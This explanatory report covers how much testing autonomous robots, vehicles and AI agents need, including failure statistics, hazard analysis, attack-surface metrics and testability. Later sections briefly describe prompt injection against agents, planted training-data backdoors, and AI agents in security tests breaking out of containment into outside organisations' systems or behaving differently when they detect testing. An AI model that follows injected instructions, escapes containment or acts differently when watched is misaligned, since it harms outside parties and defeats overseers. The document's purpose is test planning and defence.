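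Neither study establishes how often the cars kill people. Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and a benchmark that covers every kind of road. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts crashed vehicles rather than people killed. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

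The evidence is also stronger for some failure modes than for others. Intersection crashes that set off an airbag were 95 per cent below the benchmark. There were 9 head-on crashes of that severity, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark, and that difference could be due to chance. A fleet can therefore be demonstrably safer overall while the evidence on a particular kind of crash remains weak.

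Most importantly for a test planner, Waymo drove these miles after it had decided to carry passengers without a driver. The fleet data therefore don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's argument that developers could not drive enough miles before release. Waymo describes the data as a retrospective check and uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

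Some systems have to be far more reliable than cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its average time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected time to the first failure would be 1.14 million years in a test of one unit and 114 years in a test of 10,000 units. Assuming an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's whole driving record amounts to about 11 million hours, roughly a thousandth of the 10¹⁰ hours.

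Developers usually repair faults as they find them, and reliability growth models try to predict the final failure rate from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair, 0.26 per cent after the third and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They extrapolated from these rates and estimated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

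Using two separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either. If each fails once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. But programmers may make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that checking for independence at such low failure rates would itself take an impractical number of trials.

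Systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time are an exception. If a program gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controllers and typical robots handle at least ten inputs a second, so few autonomous systems qualify.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering other kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and records of good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies stronger claims than testing alone, but in their view it still does not justify claims of ultra-high dependability.

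A failure-free record proves little by itself. Suppose an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then sees *t* hours without a failure. The chance of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without a failure, and only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

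*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Reducing the trials with other evidence

Every assessor begins with some opinion of a system's safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so the writer and his colleagues asked to what extent driving adds to the confidence that developers already have.

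Suppose, as a simplified case, that a car causes deaths either as often as human drivers do or a tenth as often. If earlier evidence makes the two equally likely, the developer needs about 300 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent sure that the car has the lower death rate. If earlier evidence already makes the developer 90 per cent sure, 76 million such miles are enough.

The saving is only as trustworthy as the 90 per cent figure. According to the message, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to use an expert's judgement cautiously. Suppose an expert is 99.9 per cent sure that an emergency stop fails less than once in a million uses, but knows nothing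 about how often it fails otherwise. An assessor who assumes the worst must treat the stop as always failing if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the expert's 0.1 per cent doubt.

Mathematical proof can reduce the trials if engineers design the system for it. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes designs whose structure gives assessors a simple formula. For example, a complex program might steer the delivery robot while a very simple one stops it whenever a scanner detects something within half a metre. Testers show that the complex program mishandles fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000. Engineers try to prove the simple program correct, and judge that there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains any fault at all. The chance that both let the robot hit an obstacle is then at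 most

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The testers need about 3,000 trials for this instead of 3 million. Multiplying the two probabilities is easier to justify here than for two tested programs, because one is the chance of failing on a particular occasion and the other is the chance that a fault exists. But if both programs rely on the scanner, a glass door that it can't detect will make both fail. The figure for the simple program is also a judgement that nobody can check by counting failures.

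Simulation helps by testing situations that ordinary driving rarely produces. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results provide evidence about deaths that the fleet data can't yet provide. However, reconstructed human crashes don't include any new kind of crash that the software might cause.

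### How analysts list failure modes

Engineers have to list the possible failures, a step called hazard analysis, before they can limit how often each may happen. In the traditional method, failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the parts one by one and ask how each could fail and what would follow. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from controllers and their commands. The Department of Defense includes STPA among its methods for planning tests of autonomous systems.

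An STPA team first names the losses to prevent, such as injury to a pedestrian, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as the robot moving while someone is too close. The team then examines every command in four ways. Here are the results for "brake".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot does not give it | It fails to brake for a child |
| The robot gives it at the wrong place | It stops on a tram track |
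| The robot gives it too early or too late | It brakes after touching the child |
| The robot ends it too soon or too late | It releases the brake on a slope |

The team turns each unsafe command into a requirement stating what the robot must not do, then looks for possible causes. Four commands (drive, brake, steer and unlock) produce sixteen such entries, not counting conditions such as ice, crowds or a low battery.

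Two competent analysts will rarely produce the same list of failure modes, even at the same level of detail. One who has worked on trams will think of the tram track, while another may not. Analysts also disagree about whether some behaviour is unacceptable, such as blocking a pavement for a minute, and whether to include a cyclist who swerves round the robot into traffic. The method doesn't specify when a list is complete, so the budget often determines when they stop.

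A team can estimate how many failure modes it has missed by comparing lists made by different analysts. Suppose two analysts work separately and agree on how finely to divide failure modes. One finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second analyst therefore found 60 per cent of the first analyst's modes. If the second analyst also found 60 per cent of all the modes, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. Together they have listed 36, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

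### Whether the number of modes predicts the work

A longer list of failure modes doesn't necessarily require more trials. If the robot completes 3,000 ordinary trips without any failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its total failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rate for each mode must then also be below 1 in 1,000, however many modes are listed.

The number of failure modes matters more when testers stage each situation separately. They often have to push a dummy into the robot's path, for instance, because they can't wait for children to run in front of it. Staging also greatly reduces the number of trials needed, as in this invented example.

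| Failure mode | Tolerable rate per trip | How often the situation arises | Permitted failures per situation | Staged trials at 3/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a child who runs out | 1 in 10 million | 1 trip in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Traps a wheelchair user against a wall | 1 in 10,000 | 1 trip in 20 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| Leaves the compartment unlocked | 1 in 1,000 | Every trip | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

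Establishing the limit for children would take 30 million ordinary trips but only 3,000 staged trials. The staged trials work only if the staged children resemble real ones and the planner knows how often real children run out. The method also covers only accidents, because an attacker can create the dangerous situation on purpose.

The table suggests a better predictor than the bare count:

trials ≈ Σ over modes (3 × frequency of the situation / tolerable failure rate)

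A planner can estimate both quantities before the robot exists, from surveys of the route and from what regulators will accept. The total, like the other counts, depends on how finely the analyst divides the list. For example, separate tests for children who come out from behind parked cars and children who come out of doorways, held to the same standard, would add another 3,000 trials.

The formula also assumes that the robot will pass. A design that fails on the first day needs repairs and new tests, and a planner would also like to predict that from the design. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from measures such as program structure, on the grounds that the methods available at the time did not give trustworthy results.

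### Failure modes nobody has seen

Even a careful list will omit some modes, and testers can estimate how often they will meet one. The Good–Turing estimate, which can measure how varied a route is, works for failures too. If a team logs 1,000 representative runs and finds 12 failure modes that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next run will show a new mode is about

12 / 1,000 = 1.2 per cent

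To see why, suppose we take one run out of the log at random. Its failure mode would be missing from the other 999 runs only if that mode occurred once in the log. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 runs, assuming no run had two such modes.

If customers then order 500 deliveries a day, the company should expect about six failures of unfamiliar kinds on the first day. The estimate doesn't indicate how serious they will be, since a scratched gatepost and a broken leg count equally. It's based on only 12 modes, so it's also uncertain by several tenths of a percentage point. An estimate of zero wouldn't mean that the list was complete, because a mode that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000.

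The estimate requires test runs, so it isn't available when the first budget is set. But a planner could calculate it from the logs of an earlier model or an early prototype and use it to decide how much more testing to pay for.

### The long tail

A system's failures have a long tail when many different modes, each very rare, together account for much of the risk. Suppose two robots each fail on 1 trip in 1,000. Robot A has a single fault that appears at that rate, while Robot B has a long tail of 1,000 faults that each appear once in a million trips.

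After 10,000 trips, each robot has failed about ten times. Robot A has failed the same way every time, so once its developers find and repair the cause, it no longer fails. Robot B has probably failed in ten different ways. Repairing all ten leaves 990 faults and lowers the failure rate by only 1 per cent. The developers would need about 690,000 trips to halve the rate and about 2.3 million to cut it by 90 per cent, even if every repair worked.

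The two robots have the same overall failure rate but differ in the number of failure modes seen exactly once, which is zero for Robot A and about ten for Robot B. For Robot B, the Good–Turing estimate of the rate of failures from unseen modes is 1 in 1,000, the same as its overall failure rate, so nearly every future failure will be of a kind the developers haven't seen. If most failures in an early prototype's log are of kinds that occurred only once, its developers should expect a long test programme.

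### Evidence lost after an update

Repairs create a further problem because the trial formula applies only to a system that stays the same. If the delivery robot fails on trip 2,900 of 3,000 and the team corrects the software, the first 2,899 successes came from the old version. The correction probably makes the robot safer, but it might also introduce a new fault, so a strict tester would start counting again.

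Waymo, which runs a large fleet, added about 51 million miles to its published total between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a new software version could drive the 14 million miles needed to test it against the human benchmark for serious injuries in under four weeks, if it had no such crash. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take about 16 months. A company that drove at this pace and replaced its software every month could just about collect enough statistical evidence on serious injuries for each version, but not enough on deaths.

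Waymo instead pools the results of all its versions, because dividing the miles between versions would reduce statistical power. Studies of automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a fair way to measure the technology's effect so far, but it can hide a bad update. A new version as dangerous as a human driver would have about two serious crashes in its first 10 million miles, yet the pooled reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95 per cent to about 91 per cent. Waymo therefore checks each candidate version against acceptance criteria before release.

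Some of the earlier evidence usually survives, and developers use regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, to find out how much. Tate and Sparrow expect this to continue throughout an autonomous system's life, occasionally even after it has entered service. A planner can include it in the estimate:

trials in a year ≈ initial trials × (1 + number of updates × share repeated after each)

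The invented robot needs 7,500 staged trials at first. If the team updates it twelve times a year and repeats a third of the trials after each update, the first year's total is 37,500. If every update retrains the network that detects people, the team may have to repeat all 7,500 trials each time, which would bring the total to 97,500.

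## Attack surface

The estimate of staged trials depends on how often a dangerous situation arises by chance, but an attacker can create one deliberately. Suppose a certain sticker on a lamp post makes the delivery robot misread the pavement. The robot may complete millions of ordinary trips without passing anything like it, then crash when a vandal puts one up. On this view, exposure to adversaries makes a system hard to test, regardless of its complexity, surroundings and ordinary failures.

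The attack surface is the proposed measure of this exposure. NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A system should need more testing if it has more of these points or if they allow more harm.

### How an attacker changes the statistics

Ordinary statistical testing estimates an average. If D(x) is the share of ordinary use in which input *x* occurs, and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on it, then

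ordinary failure rate = Σ D(x) · f(x)

An attacker chooses the input, so the relevant quantity is

failure rate under attack = the largest f(x) among inputs the attacker can produce

Even if f(x) is close to 1 for the sticker, the sticker barely changes the average because D(x) is tiny. More ordinary trips make the estimate of the average more precise but provide almost no information about the maximum.

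The attacker still has to find a sticker that works, which may take many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A safety team testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would stop after 3,000 trials without a failure, which is poor protection against someone who can try 3,000 times unnoticed. Real attackers often need fewer attempts because they learn from each one.

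Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, recommend adversarial testing where designed experiments are inadequate. Analysts work out where the system is most likely to perform unacceptably and concentrate the tests there. In one version, a learning program controls the simulated surroundings and is rewarded for defeating the autonomous system, which learns to resist. A prototype called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool runs the autonomy software in a virtual environment and searches for conditions where the software performs badly or a small change in input has a large effect. Testers use the results to choose physical tests, then use those tests to correct the simulation.

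Such a search can also find weaknesses that don't matter. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a fault that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C, and they want experts to estimate how likely such conditions are. Likelihood is a good filter for accidents but not for attacks, because a pattern that never occurs in nature still deserves attention if it costs a pound to print. For attacks, testers should estimate the attacker's cost instead.

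Security testing also needs a different stopping rule, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks. A planner could stop testing an opening once specialists have attacked it for a set time, for instance 200 hours, without a serious success. Five openings would then take 1,000 hours. This is the simplest way a count of openings could predict labour, but the 200-hour figure is a judgement about how determined the attackers will be.

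### Manadhata and Wing's metric

Michael Howard introduced the phrase "attack surface" to software security in a 2003 magazine article, according to *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018). The paper reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 71 per cent neither defined it nor cited a definition. The remaining definitions fell into six themes. One lists features such as open network connections, while another covers all the code and services available to users. Two teams reporting the attack surface of the same product could therefore have counted different things.

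The computer scientists Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing gave the phrase a formula in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). Mussa (2016), in *Quantifying the Security Risk of Discovering and Exploiting Software Vulnerabilities*, sets out the steps. The analyst begins by listing three kinds of resource that an attacker could use:

- **Methods** are functions in the program that receive data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points). A function is a direct entry point if it reads outside data itself, and an indirect one if it gets the data from a direct entry point.
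- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
- **Untrusted data items** are the data that an attacker can send or receive by way of the system, such as the contents of a shared file.

The analyst then divides each resource's damage potential by the effort needed to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on its privilege, meaning how much the system lets it do. For a channel or a data item, it depends on the type. Effort depends on the access rights that an attacker must first obtain. Adding up each kind separately gives three totals:

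attack surface = ⟨ Σ privilege/access, Σ channel type/access, Σ data type/access ⟩

The analyst also chooses the numbers. The only rule is that greater privileges, more dangerous types, and access rights that are harder to obtain get higher numbers.

For the delivery robot, suppose privilege is 1 for an ordinary function, 3 for one that can affect driving and 5 for full control of the computer. Access is 1 for anyone, 2 for a customer and 4 for staff. Each type of channel and data item has a value from 1 to 4.

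| Resource | Kind | Damage potential ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an order | Method | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Report position to the customer | Method | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Accept remote steering | Method | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Install a software update | Method | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 |
| Mobile data link | Channel | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.50 |
| Bluetooth signal for unlocking | Channel | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
| Service socket | Channel | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 |
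| Map file | Data item | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Delivery log | Data item | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

The robot's attack surface is ⟨3.0, 3.5, 1.0⟩. If a programmer forgot to require a staff login for remote steering, that method's contribution would rise from 0.75 to 3.0 and the total for methods from 3.0 to 5.25. The metric is useful for this kind of comparison because it highlights small changes that matter a lot.

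Other comparisons depend on the analyst's numbers. Suppose the team could remove either the update function or the two functions that customers use. Removing updates leaves a method total of 1.75, and removing the customer functions leaves 2.0, so removing updates looks better. If the analyst had rated full control at 3.5 instead of 5, which the rule allows, the totals would be 1.75 and 1.625, and removing the customer functions would look better. The formula also doesn't rank two designs when one is lower on some of the three totals but higher on others, such as a design with fewer methods but more channels.

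A team can list openings by hand from an interface design, but the full method needs source code, so planners get its results later than they would like. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) add in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* that the method required expert judgement and manual work, and that Manadhata and Wing measured only direct entry points and left indirect ones for future research.

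### Whether a larger surface means more vulnerabilities

Manadhata and colleagues checked the metric against two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Mussa reports that Wu-FTPD had the larger attack surface, measured by methods, and also more reported vulnerabilities. This supports the metric only weakly, because random guessing would rank two programs correctly half the time.

The result of such a check can depend on how researchers count vulnerabilities. Mussa gives figures for two versions of the Apache web server. Version 1.3 had 18 new vulnerabilities in 50,712 lines of code, while version 2.2 had 11 in 222,029 lines. The older version had 1.6 times as many vulnerabilities but about 7 times as many per line. Size alone would have wrongly predicted more vulnerabilities in version 2.2, so another metric could predict better. However, the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends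 on how hard people look for them. About half of the Apache releases that Mussa examined had no new vulnerabilities, possibly because few people used them.

Later researchers asked where in a program the vulnerabilities are. Theisen and colleagues used crash reports to identify the exposed code in Windows 8. When a program crashes, the computer can record a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and the order in which they called one another. Users must be able to reach any code in a trace from a user's crash, so the researchers counted that code as part of the attack surface, leaving out crashes caused by hardware. They checked how many known vulnerabilities were in the Windows binaries (compiled program files) that appeared in the traces.

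| Source of the crashes | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Users' applications | 40.2% | 66.7% |
| The core of the operating system | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Tests with deliberately malformed data | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Applications and core together | 48.4% | 94.6% |

The combined share of binaries must be slightly wrong, because it is larger than the sum of its two parts, but an exposed binary still held, on average, about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as an unexposed one. Theisen, Murphy and Williams (2017), in *Risk-based attack surface approximation*, found a similar pattern in the Firefox browser, where 15.8 per cent of the files held 73.6 per cent of the vulnerabilities.

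These results are good evidence that security testers should start with exposed code, but weaker evidence that exposure causes vulnerabilities. Researchers and attackers look hardest at code they can reach, so unexposed code may hold flaws nobody has found. The comparison of binaries also doesn't adjust for size, and exposed binaries may simply be larger.

The Windows researchers also built a model to try to predict which binaries had vulnerabilities from 29 measures, including size, complexity and how much the code had changed. On all the code, the model found 7 per cent of the vulnerable binaries. Restricting it to exposed code raised this to 10 per cent, and half of the binaries it flagged were false alarms. Knowing the attack surface improved the predictions, but they were still far too poor for planning tests.

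These studies have two further limitations for a planner. Crash reports come from software already in use, so a new design has none. Every study also measured vulnerabilities, whereas a planner wants to know how many hours testing will take. A program with many flaws near the surface may be quick to test if the testers find them in the first week, although repairs and retests would follow.

### Openings in an autonomous system

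Haugh and colleagues observe that an autonomous system can be open to attacks that would matter less if a person were operating it. In their two examples, a cyberattack might stop an uncrewed aircraft from recognising other aircraft, or an illusion of something nearby might repeatedly trigger its collision avoidance. A human pilot would probably look out of the window and ignore the illusion.

Sensors are therefore part of an autonomous system's attack surface. In the delivery robot, the functions that read the camera, the laser scanner and the satellite positioning unit all affect driving, so each has a privilege of 3. Anyone on the street can hold something up to the camera, and the team can't prevent this with a password as it can restrict remote steering. For simplicity, we assume the other two sensors are just as easy to influence. Each function then contributes 3 ÷ 1 = 3, and together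 they raise the total for methods from 3 to 12.

Safety devices can also create openings for attack. Haugh and colleagues list attacks designed to trigger a system's fail-safe behaviour as a problem that needs research. A simple program that stops the robot whenever the scanner detects something close makes accidents less likely, but it also lets someone hold up deliveries by placing a cardboard box in the robot's path.

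An attacker can also act before the robot leaves the factory. Haugh and colleagues describe image-recognition systems that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by the brightness of the picture. That was an accident, but someone who can add pictures to the training data could plant a similar shortcut on purpose. If the robot learns to ignore anyone carrying a particular umbrella, its tests will look normal unless a tester brings that umbrella. The planner therefore has to budget for checking the training pictures, which a list of openings in the finished robot would not include.

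Model updates create a similar opening, and one corrupted update can reach a whole fleet overnight. Attackers can corrupt an update through the supplier's computers or the staff who approve releases. They can also attack through remote operators' commands, traffic data and messages from other robots, so each of these inputs needs tests with forged, delayed and repeated messages as well as correct ones.

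An attacker could use any document that a software agent reads. The attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow it as though it came from the user. This is called prompt injection. The agent's tools, such as programs for searching files or sending messages, may also return text written by an attacker, and the actions they perform determine how much harm that text can do.

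Adding up separate scores, as Manadhata and Wing do, fits agents badly. An agent that reads public web pages but can't act can do little harm beyond giving a wrong answer. An agent that can send money but reads only its owner's words gives outsiders no way to instruct it. The serious danger appears when one agent does both, so it makes more sense to multiply the number of untrusted sources by the number of tools that can act:

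tests ≈ sources × tools × attacks per pair × repetitions

For an agent with 5 sources and 8 tools, testing each source-tool pair with 20 attacks, each repeated 10 times because the agent may respond differently each time, takes 8,000 tests. Adding a sixth source would add 1,600 tests, and adding a ninth tool instead would add 1,000. The formula gives a rough estimate of the number of tests, and it leaves out attacks that use several tools in sequence. The 20 attacks are also a weakness, because attackers will write new ones once they know what the developer tested.

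A developer can measure how much each connection contributes by running the same attacks while switching on one source or tool at a time. The results should include the success rate after one attempt and after many. If the agent resists 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a count of openings leaves out

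A count of entry points doesn't measure how far an attacker can get after entering. Suppose one version of the robot runs the Bluetooth unlocking program on the same computer as the driving software, and another runs it on a separate chip with no connection to the wheels. Both versions have the same entry points and the same score, but in the first, an attacker who takes over the unlocking program may be able to steer the robot.

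Munaiah and Meneely object in *Beyond the Attack Surface* that software systems are much more complicated than their surfaces. They propose two measures based on a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Proximity measures how close a function is to the attack surface. The "risky walk" measure uses PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by how often someone following links at random would land on them. Risky walk follows random moves between functions instead, with a probability attached to each step. For example, if the chance of getting from the unlocking program to the shared message system is 10 per cent, and from there to the driving software is 50 per cent, this route has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the wheels. With the separate chip, the chance is zero. These probabilities would be hard to justify for a new design.

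Learned components raise a different difficulty, because an attacker can defeat them through their normal input. A camera counts as one opening whether it feeds a light meter with a few settings to check or a pedestrian-recognition network that accepts more possible images than anyone could test. Closing unused connections doesn't help, since the attack arrives as an ordinary picture through a connection the robot needs. A planner should at least list learned components separately and give each its own budget for adversarial search.

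A bad design can also get a better score. If the developers replaced the robot's four methods with a single general command that gave customers full control, the total for methods would fall from 3.0 to 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, even though any customer could then rewrite the robot's software. A developer who had to meet a limit on attack surface might make smaller versions of the same mistake.

Attack surface predicts, at best, how hard a system's security testing will be. Other tests can be hard even when the attack surface is small. An uncrewed submarine that surveys the underside of sea ice has no radio contact for days, and few people can get near it, but its developers still need a ship and a crew for each set of trials, which must fit into a short polar season. A large attack surface doesn't always make security testing hard, either. An online shop has thousands of openings, but its developers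 can run most of their security tests automatically overnight.

### Keeping the system under test contained

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in security tests had broken into the real computer systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, and Anthropic's cases occurred in tests that staff had misconfigured. Both companies' tests were meant to measure a risk but harmed people who had not agreed to take part.

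Testers of physical systems have long faced a similar problem. Haugh and colleagues warn that an autonomous system's software will probably still have major bugs when the system reaches the test range, which is dangerous if it carries weapons or moves fast. Testers can put a fence around a prototype vehicle and give someone a stop switch. An agent with an internet connection has no such physical limits and may do damage before anyone reads the log.

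The test environment has its own attack surface, which is exposed to the agent inside it. This includes every connection the agent could use to get out, such as the service that installs software packages, the system that looks up internet addresses and the program that records scores. Like an outside attacker, the agent searches for inputs that the designers didn't consider. Even a small escape rate matters when there are many tests. If the agent escapes in 1 run in 10,000, then 100,000 runs would produce ten escapes on average.

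Containment takes labour and calendar time before the first useful test. A team whose agent uses eight outside services can build a replica of each. If each replica takes one engineer two weeks, that is 16 weeks of work, and the replicas must be updated whenever the real services change. The team also has to attack the environment itself before each series of tests, monitor the runs and give somebody the authority to stop them. This work grows with the number of tools and with the agent's skill, because a more capable model may escape an environment that contained an earlier one.

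Cutting every outside connection is easier, but it prevents the agent from doing the work the team wants to test. Replicas of the outside services are more realistic as long as the agent doesn't recognise them, since some systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

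## Whether behaviour can be specified, observed and judged

An analyst can count a system's connections, conditions, failure modes and openings for attack, and larger systems usually have more of all of them. Another view is that size matters less than testability, or how readily tests reveal a system's faults. A program that sorts a billion records has more possible inputs than anyone could try. But one sentence can specify what it should do, testers can generate any input they like, and a short second program can check that the output is complete and in order. A delivery robot that meets a man sitting on the pavement has few options, but its testers may disagree about which is right.

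### Four properties that make testing easier

Specifiability is how precisely people can state beforehand what a system should do. Leahy and colleagues give the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Even this precise-looking rule depends on what the machine perceives, what it then decides and how it carries out the decision. Engineers need requirements for all three and describe each in different terms.

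Controllability is how easily testers can put the system into a chosen situation or internal state. For example, they can unplug a robot's camera in seconds, but they may have to wait months to test it in snow. Observability is how much testers can see of what the system did and why.

Testers also need an oracle. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines this as any person or mechanism that decides whether a program behaved correctly in a test. The difficulty of finding a reliable and practical oracle is called the oracle problem. A person can judge a few dozen trials, but thousands of trials need an automatic oracle. Automatic oracles usually check conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. For example, an oracle that only detects contact would pass a trip on which a child had to jump out of the robot's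 way.

Bertolino and Strigini use "coverage" for the chance that an oracle rejects a trial it should reject. Lower coverage means more trials are needed. If the oracle detects a share *c* of failures and misses the rest at random, the 3/*p* rule becomes 3/(*c* · *p*). With a coverage of 60 per cent, the number of trips needed to support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 rises from 3,000 to 5,000.

### How a fault stays hidden

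The computer scientist Jeffrey Voas developed the best-known measure of testability in the early 1990s. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller explain that a fault causes a visible failure only if three things happen in order. The test must execute the faulty code. The code must then corrupt the program's internal state. A plus sign typed instead of a multiplication sign doesn't do this when both numbers are 2, because the result is still correct. Finally, the wrong value must affect the output. If a robot misjudges a distance by five centimetres but would have stopped anyway, an observer won't see the error.

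Voas's method estimates a probability for each step. A tool runs the program on random inputs and records how often a given line executes. It then makes small changes to the line and counts how often the program's internal state differs as a result. Finally, it overwrites a value in memory and counts how often the output changes. The tool needs no oracle, because it only compares the altered program with the original.

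Suppose a line in the robot's software executes on 2 per cent of trips. Voas and Miller illustrate the other two steps with a change that corrupts the state in 345 of 1,000 executions and an overwritten value that affects the output in 3 of 10 attempts. If we multiply the three estimates, the chance that one trip reveals a fault in this line is

0.02 × 0.345 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0021

Testers can raise this chance by staging the situation that makes the line execute, or by adding an internal check that catches, say, 90 per cent of corrupted states before they reach the output.

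| Kind of test | Chance that one trial reveals the fault | Trials for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips, watching only what the robot does | 0.0021 | about 1,450 |
| Ordinary trips with the internal check | 0.0062 | about 480 |
| Staged trials, watching only what the robot does | 0.10 | 28 |
| Staged trials with the internal check | 0.31 | 9 |

Better control and observation reduce the number of trials about 160-fold, although the program is no smaller. But the check must be in the right place. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) note in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* that an oracle can miss a fault if it has no access to the corrupted state, or if the state is no longer corrupted at the point where the oracle checks it.

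### What a testability score can establish

Voas and Miller hoped that testability would help with programs that must almost never fail, which would otherwise need too many trials. If developers could show that any fault in their program would cause failures at a rate of at least *h*, then *T* trials without a failure would give a confidence of

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

that the program has no faults at all. With *h* = 0.002, about 1,500 trials give 95 per cent confidence. Voas and Miller called the technique experimental and had not established that industrial programs could be testable enough for it to work.

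Bertolino and Strigini object that this confidence is a poor guide to whether a program is free of faults. Suppose two programs pass the same 1,500 trials. If the first had a 50 per cent chance of being faulty before the trials, that chance is now at most about 5 per cent. If the second came from a team whose programs are faulty 99 times in 100, its chance of being faulty can still be as high as 83 per cent.

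They also warn against making programs more testable in Voas's sense, which means raising the chance that a faulty program fails, because any fault that testers miss would then cause more failures in service. They recommend making errors easier to see during tests without making failures more likely. For example, three teams could write separate versions of the robot's speed control, and the robot could follow the majority. A mistake in one version would show up in the test log as a disagreement, but on the street the robot would follow the other two versions.

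Most of these estimates need working code, but Voas and Miller offer a measure for the design stage, the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. A module that takes 100,000 combinations of speed and distance and returns "brake" or "don't brake" has a ratio of 50,000 to 1. Many internal values lead to the same answer, so errors in those values tend not to show in the output. Designers can keep such modules few and simple, or have them return more information, such as the calculated stopping distance.

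A network that reduces a camera image to "person" or "no person" has a very high ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, which correctly indicates that testers will learn little from its outputs alone. But the ratio doesn't account for how often each input occurs, and it doubles if an engineer records an input such as speed in steps half as large. It is more useful for deciding where to add internal checks than for estimating test hours.

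### Perception, reasoning or selection

An internal check on an autonomous system has to show where a decision went wrong. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) divide decision-making into three stages in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. In the perception stage, the system establishes what is there. In the reasoning stage, it works out what that means and what may happen next, and in the selection stage, it chooses an action.

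Sparrow and colleagues' main example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but not tried to avoid her. Writing while the investigation was still under way, they set out several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the developers would have to correct |
|---|---|
| The car took the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag | Perception |
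| It misjudged where she was in relation to the road | Perception |
| It predicted that she would be out of the way in time | Reasoning |
| It recognised the hazard but left the response to the safety driver, because such alarms were often false | Selection, and the division of work between car and driver |

All four look the same to an observer on the pavement. The team could repeat the test to confirm that the car doesn't brake, but they still wouldn't know which part to repair or which tests to repeat afterwards. Haugh and colleagues expect diagnosis without measurements of internal states to be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

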